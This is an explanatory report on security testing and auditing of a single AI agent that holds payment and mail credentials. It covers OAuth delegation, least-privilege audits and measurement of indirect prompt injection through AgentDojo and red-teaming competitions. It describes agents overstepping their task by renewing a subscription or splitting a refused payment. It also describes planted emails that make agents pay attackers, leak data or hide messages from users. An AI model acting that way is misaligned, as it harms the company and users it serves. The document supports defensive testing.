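# Security testing and auditing of a single AI agent that acts on its own and holds credentials

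## What is being tested when an AI agent can act with real credentials?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can take actions through tools and see the results. Companies use agents to answer mail, write and run code, query databases and pay bills. Somebody has to give the agent access to the systems it needs for this work, usually through a password, key or token. Security testing means running the agent under chosen conditions to find out whether it misuses that access or whether an outsider can make it do so. Auditing means examining the agent's design, permissions and records to establish what it can do or has done.

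In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" matters because an agent with payment credentials makes whatever payments the model's output specifies, within the limits that other systems enforce, and nobody wrote the sequence of steps in advance. A conventional program with the same credentials makes only the payments its programmers provided for.

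### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command or querying a database. If the reply is a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which may take hundreds of calls. A run is one execution from first instruction to stop. A transcript is the record of a run, with the model's text, its tool calls and their results.

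The model only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the harness, opens the mailbox or sends the money.

To illustrate the division of labour, suppose a company sets up an expenses agent with an invoice workflow similar to one in OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026). The company gives the agent a token for reading the accounts mailbox, a token for looking up files on a shared drive, and a key to a payment service that accepts payments of up to $2,000 each. It tells the agent to pay invoices that match an approved purchase order and to pass everything else to the finance team. A cleaning firm emails an invoice for $640.

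1. The harness builds the prompt from the instruction, descriptions of the three tools (read mail, search the drive, submit a payment) and a request to process today's mail.
2. The model replies with a tool call to read new mail. The harness presents the mailbox token to the mail server, fetches the cleaning firm's message and adds its text to the prompt, invoice included.
3. The model replies with a search for the purchase order number on the invoice. The harness runs the search on the drive and adds the file it finds.
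4. The supplier and the amount agree, and the model replies with a tool call to pay the firm $640. The harness forwards this to the payment service, which checks the key and the limit, makes the payment and returns a reference number.
5. The model replies that it has paid the invoice. There is no tool call in this reply, so the harness stops.

By step 4 the prompt contains the company's instruction, an email from outside and a file from a drive that other employees can presumably edit. Codex labels each item in its prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but the model still receives them all as one input.

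The message in step 5 is also separate from the payment in step 4. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the outside world when the run ends. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, a tester who reads only the expenses agent's closing message will miss a payment to the wrong account.

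Anthropic says the test covers the harness and the model working together. That seems right, and if anything too narrow. Codex can send its prompts to any service that supports the same interface, so the model can change while the harness stays the same. OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from other systems. Codex's restrictions on file and network access apply to its own command-line tool, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own. A test result for the expenses agent therefore applies to one combination of model, harness, tools and permissions, and a change to any of them is a reason to test again. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, similarly advises companies in TechTarget's *AI agent security* to evaluate the agent system as a whole.

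### Credentials, permissions and attacks

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to another system who is acting. A permission is an action that the system allows the credential's holder to perform. The expenses agent's payment key is a credential, and paying up to $2,000 at a time is a permission that comes with it. Whether a particular payment was part of the job depends on the authority delegated to the agent, and OpenAI stresses that a valid credential is not enough to establish this.

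Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. NIST's definition covers users and processes that act on a user's behalf, so it fits agents. The expenses agent has to read purchase orders. If its token also gives access to the payroll folder on the same drive, the company has broken the rule, even if the agent never opens that folder.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as emails, websites and code repositories, to make the agent act for the attacker. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes "agent hijacking" as one type of indirect prompt injection, while a 2026 NIST text treats the two terms as synonyms. Anyone who can send mail to the accounts address could attack the expenses agent this way.

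The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reached the goal, and it needs a stated denominator. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that InjecAgent, a set of injection tests, yields one rate over all of an agent's outputs and another over the valid outputs alone. The first rate can make an agent look secure only because it often garbles its tool calls. For example, if an attack on the expenses agent ends in a fraudulent payment in 20 of 100 cases, and in another 20 the model produces a garbled tool call that no harness could carry out, the rate is 20% over all cases and 25% over the valid ones.

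### What testing can show and what auditing can show

The distinction predates AI agents. NIST's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), which deals with ordinary computers and networks, defines testing as exercising a system under specified conditions and comparing its actual and expected behaviour. It defines examination as inspecting and analysing things such as configurations, policies and logs. A *security audit* builds on examination. NIST defines it as an independent review of a system's records and activities to judge whether its controls are adequate, check that it complies with policy and detect breaches.

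Testing an agent involves a wider range of conditions and outcomes. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* includes the prompt, the state of the tools, the policies in force and the configuration of the model among the conditions of a test. The outcome can be a sequence of actions with effects in other systems. A simple test of the expenses agent might put fifty invoices, some genuine and some fraudulent, into a copy of the mailbox, connect the agent to a dummy payment service, and compare the payments it submits with those it should have submitted.

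NIST's guide says that testing gives a more accurate picture of security than examination does, but is more intrusive, can disrupt the systems it touches, is not comprehensive, and is less likely to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. The last drawback matters a good deal for agents. For example, the expenses agent's payment key might also allow its holder to change a supplier's bank details, because whoever issued the key left a default setting on. The agent could pass a test of fifty invoices without the model ever requesting such a change, but an auditor who reads the list of permissions will see the problem at once. The auditor can't tell from the list whether the model would ever request the change, or how often a dishonest email could cause it to. Somebody has to run the agent to find that out, and the results will cover only the emails they tried.

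The terms "testing" and "auditing" are not used consistently. *AgentLens* (2026) describes an auditor, typically a maintainer or in-house security engineer, who examines the agent before deployment, with access to its source code, prompts, tool definitions and permission settings. This auditor also runs the agent in a controlled environment to check whether a suspected weakness appears in its normal work, which is testing in NIST's terms.

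Auditing after the event depends on records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines auditability as the principle that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the auditor's job into reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. According to the paper, an auditor can inspect code and configuration before deployment but cannot see what the agent will do, and after a run nobody can recreate evidence that the system never captured.

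They also prove a result about missing records, which they say is not deep. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for payments above $1,000, and the log holds the time, amount and recipient of every payment but has no field for approvals. The rule is then undecidable for each payment above $1,000, meaning the auditor can find neither compliance nor violation, however many events the log contains. Missing context causes a similar problem. In one of their scenarios, an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version, and the record shows only the email that went out. Similarly, the expenses agent might attempt a $3,000 payment that the service refuses, then make two payments of $1,500 that the service accepts. A log of completed payments would omit the refusal, so the two payments would look unremarkable.

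### Where the assumptions of ordinary software testing fail

AI agents differ from other software partly in degree. In its request for information, NIST acknowledges that agents share many risks with ordinary programs, such as faulty authentication, but it distinguishes these from the risks that come from the model: hostile data, deliberately planted backdoors, and models that behave harmfully even though nobody has tampered with them. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

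In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) map 262 papers and list five mismatches between classical testing and agents. They concede that their "classical testing" is a simplified version that concentrates on single components, and they still consider the established methods necessary. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to good software engineers, who have long dealt with changing environments and unreliable services, but it is useful for seeing what goes wrong with the expenses agent.

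Ordinary tests assume that the same input gives the same output. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting when an agent has got worse, describes the usual test as running a function on x and asserting that the result equals y. But if the expenses agent is given the same invoice three times, it may pay it in two runs and refer it to the finance team in the other, partly because of how models generate text. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to "flaky" tests in conventional software, whose results vary between runs. Programmers can often fix a flaky test by removing the source of randomness, but here the variation belongs to the agent that the company is going to use. A single pass shows that the agent can handle the invoice correctly, but not how often it does so, which is usually what matters for a program that moves money.

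When an agent acts on its own, testers can't assume that they can write down the expected behaviour beforehand. In OpenAI's invoice example, the agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, while conventional software would stop because no rule covers the case. OpenAI considers the renewal outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences. But a tester who had not thought of subscriptions would have no test for it. Testing each tool separately would also miss the problem, because the mail reader, the file search and the payment function would all have worked correctly.

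A test can also fail an agent that serves the customer well. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The test score can't settle whether a company would want its agent to look for loopholes. Mirto and colleagues attribute this difficulty to goals such as "escalate appropriately", which are incomplete and depend on context.

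The access controls might not stop the subscription renewal, because the key is valid and, as OpenAI describes it, the supplier and the amount may both be within the allowed limits. When programmers have fixed every step of a program, a permission that the code never uses has no effect unless someone changes the program or breaks into it. Once a harness offers that permission to a model as a tool, the model can use it with a single tool call. When an agent holds credentials, it is therefore unsafe to assume that an action is acceptable because the system allowed it, and an error can lead to a real payment rather than just a wrong value on a screen.

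OpenAI suggests asking what an agent's "maximum completed effect" is, meaning the most consequential thing it can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The expenses agent has a limit of $2,000 per payment, so if nothing caps the number of payments, its maximum is $2,000 multiplied by the number it can submit before anyone looks. Reading data can also do lasting harm, because the company cannot always undo a disclosure.

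Finally, ordinary testing assumes that a program processes incoming data rather than taking instructions from it, and that testers can keep its environment fixed. A conventional invoice program only stores the free-text note on an invoice, but the expenses agent receives that note in the same prompt as the company's instructions. NIST describes the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data as an old problem in computer security, which current agents generally have by design. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) concludes that the harness should treat all content from untrusted sources as hostile and the model itself as untrusted, checking the model's output before acting on it.

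Testing an agent is difficult because strangers write many of its inputs and keep writing new ones after the test ends. NIST observes that real attackers can look for weaknesses specific to a new system, so a good result against a fixed set of known attack emails is weak evidence of how the agent will handle emails written to target it.

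## Whose authority does an agent use, and how does it get its credentials?

A hostile invoice can do more damage when the agent that reads it holds broad credentials, so it makes sense to start an audit of the expenses agent with its credentials. For each one, the auditor needs to know whose authority it carries, what it permits and how the company could withdraw it. The answers depend heavily on how the company gave the agent access.

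### Four common arrangements

The quickest arrangement is to let the agent use a person's login. Suppose Maria, who works in accounts, gives the harness her password or runs the agent under her account on her laptop. The agent can then do whatever Maria can, and its actions appear under her name in the payment service. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this kind of sharing as common but harmful to accountability. If a payment is fraudulent, the auditor may not be able to show whether Maria or the agent made it. The company also can't shut the agent out without changing Maria's password.

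A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, and several programs often share one. If a backup job, a reporting tool and the expenses agent all log in to the shared drive as "finance-service", the auditor can see that one of them opened the payroll folder, but not which one or on whose behalf. Disabling the account to stop one of them also stops the other two.

A long-lived key is a string of characters that works for months or years for anyone who has a copy. NIST points out that such a key therefore doesn't prove identity and tends to give access to everything a service offers. People leave copies unprotected in configuration files and logs. An auditor has to look for these copies as well as read the list of permissions, and can rarely be sure of finding them all. The arrangements overlap, since a shared service account may log in with a long-lived key.

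A short-lived token delegated for one task gives the auditor much more information. The company's authorisation server issues the token for one receiving system, with a list of permissions and an expiry time. The token can name both Maria and the agent. OpenAI advises companies to use such tokens and to avoid giving agents long-lived or shared credentials.

### Delegated authorisation, step by step

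OAuth is a standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that relies on OAuth. If the expenses agent's payment service offers this interface, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has the harness proceed roughly as follows:

1. The harness sends the payment service a request without a token. The service refuses. Its reply leads the harness to the right authorisation server and should list the permissions, or "scopes", that the request needs.
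2. The harness opens the authorisation server's page in Maria's browser. Maria logs in there and approves the request, so the harness never handles her password.
3. The authorisation server returns a one-time code through the browser. The harness exchanges the code for an access token, proving that it is the program that started the process and naming the payment service as the token's destination.
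4. The harness attaches the token to every request. The payment service has to check that the authorisation server issued the token for this service, and reject it otherwise.

The payment service now has evidence that Maria approved access for a particular registered program, but it may still have no evidence that an agent is acting. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, distinguishes the registered software, the person who authorised the access and the party now using that access. The distinction matters if the company's accounting software uses the same registration when Maria clicks "pay" and when the agent requests a payment.

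An extension to OAuth can make the difference visible. As Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define it, the harness sends the authorisation server a token that represents Maria and a second token that represents the agent. Maria's token may include a statement that the expenses agent is allowed to act for her. The authorisation server checks both tokens and, if its policy permits, issues a new one for the payment service. In simplified form, the new token might contain:

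```
issuer:      company-login
audience:    payment-service
expires:     10:00
scope:       submit-payment
subject:     maria
actor:       expenses-agent
```

The payment service can tell from this that the expenses agent is acting for Maria, which Jones and colleagues call delegation. If the harness sends only Maria's token, the new token has no "actor" line, and the payment service can't distinguish the agent from Maria. They call this impersonation. Even when the harness sends both tokens, the authorisation server may be set up to leave the agent out of the new token. An auditor should therefore look at a token the payment service has actually received, not just read in a design document that the agent "uses OAuth".

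The token above contains nothing about the cleaning firm, the $640 or the purchase order, and its scope covers any payment the service will accept. NIST mentions an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that allows more detailed permissions, so a token could in principle cover only a single supplier and amount. OpenAI suggests first creating a token for the task, with its purpose and limits, and having the harness exchange it for narrower credentials as the work proceeds. Either way, somebody has to decide the limits, which is difficult when the agent chooses its own steps.

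### Why agents inherit permissions nobody chose

Suppose the expenses agent is a new feature in an accounting package that the company has used for six years. The package connects to the payment service through one service account. That account can do everything that any screen needs, including registering suppliers, and the package's code controls which employees see which screens. The developers add the agent and let its harness use the existing connection. The agent can now register suppliers, although nobody considered whether it should. The only person who approved the account's permissions did so six years ago, for a program that followed fixed steps.

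An agent that borrows an employee's account also gets more access than it needs, because the employee's role covers a whole job and the agent does only one part of it. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor describes an agent for onboarding new staff that connects to payroll, ticketing and several other systems, each through a token, a key, a service account or a borrowed human account. The company has approved the agent and the platform it runs on, but the accounts fall outside the usual review, and their permissions accumulate. Katmor runs a company that sells identity security and gives no figures for how often this happens, but the problem he describes is plausible.

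OAuth doesn't remove the problem. Under the Model Context Protocol, if the payment service doesn't list the permissions a request needs, the harness should ask for all the permissions the service advertises. The advertised list is meant to be minimal, but the service's operator decides what goes on it. If the agent later needs another permission, the harness should request a new token that covers both the old permissions and the new one, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. A long task can therefore end with a much broader token than it started with.

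Combining requests can similarly give an agent more permissions than it needs. Jones and colleagues note that a token requested for several services carries every requested scope at each of them. If the harness requests one token with "read" and "write" scopes for both the mailbox and the drive, the agent gets four permissions, even if it only has to read mail and write files. Permissions can also grow after approval. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that could previously only read.

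### A small permission audit

Suppose an auditor asks the administrators of the three systems what the expenses agent's credentials allow, and compares the answers with the task.

| Credential | Permissions held | Permissions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox token | Read mail; send mail; delete mail; set forwarding rules | Read mail |
| Drive token | Read purchase orders; read all other folders; edit files; share files outside the company | Read purchase orders |
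| Payment key | Submit payments of up to $2,000; view past payments; register suppliers; change suppliers' bank details | Submit payments of up to $2,000; view past payments |

The agent holds twelve permissions but needs only four. It checks past payments to avoid paying an invoice twice. Suppose also that the payment service pays only registered suppliers and accepts at most 20 payments a day from the agent's key, and that the finance team reviews the payments every evening.

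With the four necessary permissions, the agent can misspend at most $40,000 of the company's money a day, in 20 payments of $2,000 each. All of it would go to firms the company already deals with, so the company would have a fair chance of getting it back. If the agent can also register suppliers, it can send the $40,000 to a stranger.

The permission to change bank details is worse because it affects payments that the agent doesn't make. Suppose the agent changes a builder's account number in the morning, and the finance manager pays the builder's $60,000 invoice in the afternoon. The money goes to the new account, and the agent's $2,000 limit doesn't apply because the manager made the payment. The possible loss for the day is now $100,000. The evening review might not catch the wrong account, because the payment has the right name and amount.

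The agent's most harmful action may also require two permissions together. Reading the payroll folder and sending mail are each fairly ordinary, but an agent that can do both can send everyone's salary to an outsider. OpenAI recommends reviewing capabilities in combination for this reason. Removing eight unnecessary permissions from a set of twelve also makes that review much shorter, because it reduces the number of pairs from 66 to 6.

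Katmor says the auditor should record the agent's owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, its credentials, its effective authority and how it behaves when it runs. The table covers only part of this and relies on what administrators report, so someone would still have to test whether the payment service refuses a twenty-first payment.

### Where the secret is kept

The model's context is the worst place for a credential. If a developer pastes the payment key into the agent's instructions, the harness sends it to the model with every call, and the key may end up in the transcript. The model can also repeat the key in a message or a tool call, perhaps because of instructions in a hostile email. A user can also put a secret in the context during a run. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more input, and NIST warns that an agent could use it to request a password. The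 MCP specification warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

In the usual expenses run, the harness holds the mailbox token and the model receives only the mail. This is better, but the protection depends on what else the agent can do. Under the protocol's rules, an MCP tool that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its "environment", the settings that the operating system passes to a program. An agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to read those settings, even though the credentials aren't in its prompt.

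A credential broker is a separate service that keeps the secret and either makes the request itself or issues a short-lived token. In a response to NIST, Project Navi proposes separate containers for an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a program that carries out privileged actions. This separation makes the credential harder to steal through the model, but the model can still request a bad payment, so the broker or the payment service has to check each request.

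### Issue, expiry, rotation and revocation

An administrator usually creates a long-lived key by hand, and it works until someone deletes it. An authorisation server issues tokens automatically and can set them to expire soon. The sample tokens in Jones and colleagues' standard last a minute or an hour, which limits how long a thief could use them. NIST also recommends tying a token to a cryptographic key held by the program that requested it, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key.

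A short-lived access token may expire before a long task ends, so the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the harness can exchange for new access tokens without asking Maria again. This makes the refresh token more useful to an attacker than an access token. Rotation means replacing a credential so that the old one stops working. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to rotate the refresh tokens of "public clients", which are programs that can't reliably keep a secret. Rotating a long-lived key takes more work, because the company has to update every program that uses it and may not have a complete list of those programs.

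Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. Suppose the authorisation server issues the agent a one-hour token at 9:00, and the company revokes Maria's access at 9:05. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and that whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one depends on the system. Unless the payment service checks with the authorisation server that the token is still valid, the agent may be able to keep paying invoices for another 55 minutes.

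Stopping an agent's work and revoking its credentials are separate steps. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already in progress. An auditor should ask the company to demonstrate both steps.

### Agent identity standards in late 2026

In February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The NCCoE proposes to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards to agents. These include OAuth; OpenID Connect, which handles login; and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. The project would initially exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. One of its questions for the public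 is how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and offers an online resource hub. The centre is still collecting feedback and has not yet published the practice guide that the concept paper names as the final product. In October, NIST published a second blog post on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

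The "SI" in the project's name stands for "super intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in some recent US government texts. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI agent" much as NIST earlier defined an AI agent, so an auditor can treat the two terms as equivalent here.

More general work on tokens has gone further, and in September NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines are for government agencies and cloud providers, but the expenses agent's tokens need the same protection.

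The current authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, forbid a tool server from passing the token it received on to another service, so the server has to obtain a separate one. A program also must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another (list of changes to the Model Context Protocol, 2026). But authorisation is still optional in MCP, so an auditor who finds an MCP connection can't assume that any of these protections are in place.

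OpenAI's August guide for companies, which is vendor advice with no formal standing, recommends giving an agent an identity separate from any employee's. This identity would have several parts, including a list of the agent's software components, the program that is running and the current task.

### Do agents need identities of their own?

Few people dispute that a system receiving a request should be able to tell an agent from its user. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating them. People disagree about whether existing identity systems can provide this.

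*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation, argues that existing standards can handle authorisation for agents. It points out that companies have long had background programs that work for absent users and deal with several authorisation servers. Agents make these situations more common, but the July changes to MCP handle them with established methods. NIST takes a similar view, although it expects the standards to evolve.

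The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that traditional systems fail because they assume long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived, update themselves and may act for many users at once. It proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity, bound to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model, which other systems would check at every critical operation. Aegis Labs (2026) goes further and calls agents a third class of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, that needs its own authorisation model. Aegis promotes its own specifications for such a model.

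The Coalition seems to overstate the failure, since SPIFFE already gives identities to running programs. But the Coalition's proposal would solve a problem for auditors. A token that names only "expenses-agent" looks the same after the company switches to a different model. If the identity included the code and model, the payment service could refuse an untested version.

A reader commenting on NIST's blog post objects that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. This is true, but it's hard to see how a new kind of identity would help. In OpenAI's subscription example, the payment service could correctly identify the agent and whoever it is acting for, and still make the payment. Preventing the payment requires a limit on the task or a separate approval.

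Existing standards look adequate for establishing who is acting and on whose behalf, where companies use them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST of a gap between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have put in place. The standards also still need some work. McGuinness observes that OAuth has a field for naming the actor but no consistent way of using it across token types, so an auditor may find the same agent represented differently in two systems.

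## How do outside systems endanger an agent, and how is its resistance measured?

A stranger can try to misuse the expenses agent's payment key without stealing it. The agent already holds the key and reads whatever arrives at the accounts address, so the stranger can send an email written to make the agent pay. If this works, the payment service receives a valid token that correctly names both Maria and the agent. Testers measure an agent's resistance to this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, by attacking the agent, and the results depend heavily on who attacks it and how hard they try.

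### What comes in and what goes out

Text written by outsiders can reach the model through emails, web pages, files, tool results and tool descriptions. Files are easier to overlook than emails and web pages, because a document that an employee saved to the shared drive last year may still contain a supplier's wording. Tool results contain text from the company that runs the tool and often from its other customers. For example, a list of past payments may include notes that suppliers typed. The harness puts tool descriptions in the prompt at the start of the run, before the agent has done anything. If an outside firm runs the tool server, it writes those descriptions and can change them later.

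An attacker doesn't need to know whose agent will read the text. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

An agent sends out data and acts on other systems through its tools, such as those for sending mail, sharing files and submitting payments. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that a tool that only fetches web pages or loads images can also leak stolen data, because each request goes to somebody's server. Some attacks harm the company without sending any data to an outsider, for example by making the agent delete an email about a disputed invoice.

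### Why models don't reliably separate instructions from data

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

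Current language models have no equivalent, since they receive the company's instructions and strangers' emails as one input. Labelling the parts and training models to give the company's instructions more weight makes them more likely to follow those instructions, but no other program enforces this, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats these measures.

Much of an agent's work is acting on what documents contain, so developers can't simply train models to ignore instructions in them. The expenses agent is supposed to act on the amount, bank account and date in an invoice, but not on a sentence meant to change the rules for approving payments. The payment details and the sentence come from the same sender in the same file, so the agent has to judge which requests the company would want it to follow.

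Willison complains that developers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. They then dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker, but the victim of an indirect prompt injection is the user. OpenAI's own tests suggest that agents are also weaker against indirect attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat, while attacks hidden in content that an agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The two sets of attacks probably differ in more than their route, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

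### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three blocks the theft.

Before the permission audit, the expenses agent met all three conditions. It could read the payroll folder, strangers could email it, and it could send mail and share files outside the company. With only the four permissions it needs, it still reads private data (mail, purchase orders and past payments) and emails from strangers. But it can no longer send mail or share files, so payments are the only way it can send data out. If a payment carries a free-text reference, a dishonest supplier who is already registered could in principle receive a few words of company data in it. The company could mostly prevent this by having the payment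 service accept only an invoice number as the reference.

The condition covers only data theft, so an auditor who relied on it alone would miss other harm, such as a hijacked agent paying a fake invoice without disclosing anything. Under Anthropic's wider description, any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed. That still seems too narrow for the expenses agent, which would be at risk from a fake invoice even if it had no access to private data.

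GitHub, a service on which programmers store and share code, offers a tool server that connects agents to its service through the Model Context Protocol. Willison explains that this one server met all three conditions. An agent using it could read problem reports filed by any member of the public, open the user's private code, and submit proposed changes that exposed the private code to outsiders. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack that combined these functions. Each function was ordinary, and a programmer might well want all of them.

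Willison lists 17 products against which researchers reported this kind of data theft between April 2023 and June 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The companies fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave rather than by making the model better at ignoring hostile text. A company can block that route only if it controls all the tools. When a user connects an email tool from one supplier to a file tool from another, both suppliers may be unaware of the combination.

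### Building a test from two tasks

AgentDojo, an open-source testing framework from ETH Zurich, builds each test from a user task, which is legitimate work, and an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. The tester plants instructions for the injection task in something the agent will read while doing the user task. As NIST explains, a test counts as a successful hijacking if the agent completes the injection task. AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank) and the tools the agent uses in them, so no real money moves.

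A test of the expenses agent could work the same way. The user task would be to process today's mail and pay the approved invoices, and the injection task might be to register a supplier that doesn't exist. The tester would put the hostile instructions in one of the emails, run the agent, and then check whether the fake supplier appears in the register. The tester should also check whether the agent paid the genuine invoices, because an agent that stops work at the first odd email would resist every attack but be useless to the finance team.

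This design makes it easy to produce many tests, since ten user tasks and five injection tasks give fifty combinations. But the tester also has to choose the wording of the attack, and the attack's success rate on the same fifty combinations can range from very low to very high depending on that wording.

### From 11% to 81%

In January 2025, NIST published an exercise that showed how large this effect can be. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test agents running the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model was then among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

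CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios and adding injection tasks for three risks it didn't cover: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to the user's contacts. They often got the agent to carry out all three.

They then organised a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The red team wrote new attacks against this model using a random selection of the user tasks in the office workspace. They measured the results on held-back user tasks from the same setting, so that an attack could not succeed merely by fitting the details of the tasks used to develop it. The best existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the best new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which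 they were not designed for.

The 11% correctly measured how the agent handled known attacks, but it is not an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. Developers can train a model against published attacks, so its score on a fixed list may improve much faster than its resistance to new ones.

Fixed lists are still useful because they are cheap to run, and a company can use the same one before and after an update to see whether old weaknesses have come back. Failing a fixed list shows that an agent has a real problem, but passing shows much less, so testers should then try an adaptive attack, meaning one developed against that particular agent or its defences. Adaptive tests show only what those attackers found in the time they had, so the 81% could have been higher with another month's work.

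### The public competition of 2026

A few specialists can try only a limited number of ideas, so the security company Gray Swan opened the testing to the public. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors, so some of the companies had a stake in the results. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which at least made it harder to single out one company.

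Each scenario specified a legitimate task, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action for the attacker to cause. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Participants got more help than most real attackers would, because they could read the agent's conversation up to the point of insertion and knew which action they had to cause. But they could insert text only once per attempt and couldn't adapt it as the agent responded.

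CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants successfully attacked every model at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

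The rates look low partly because participants could try out an attack many times before submitting it for judging, and every trial counts as an attempt. Overall, about 3% of attempts succeeded, but successes were about 13% of the 67,634 submissions. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the models' results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For a company whose agent does one job, the number of scenarios broken may be the more useful figure, because an attacker who finds one working email can send it again.

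#### Concealment

In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final message gave no sign of it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored the final message. In one scenario the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

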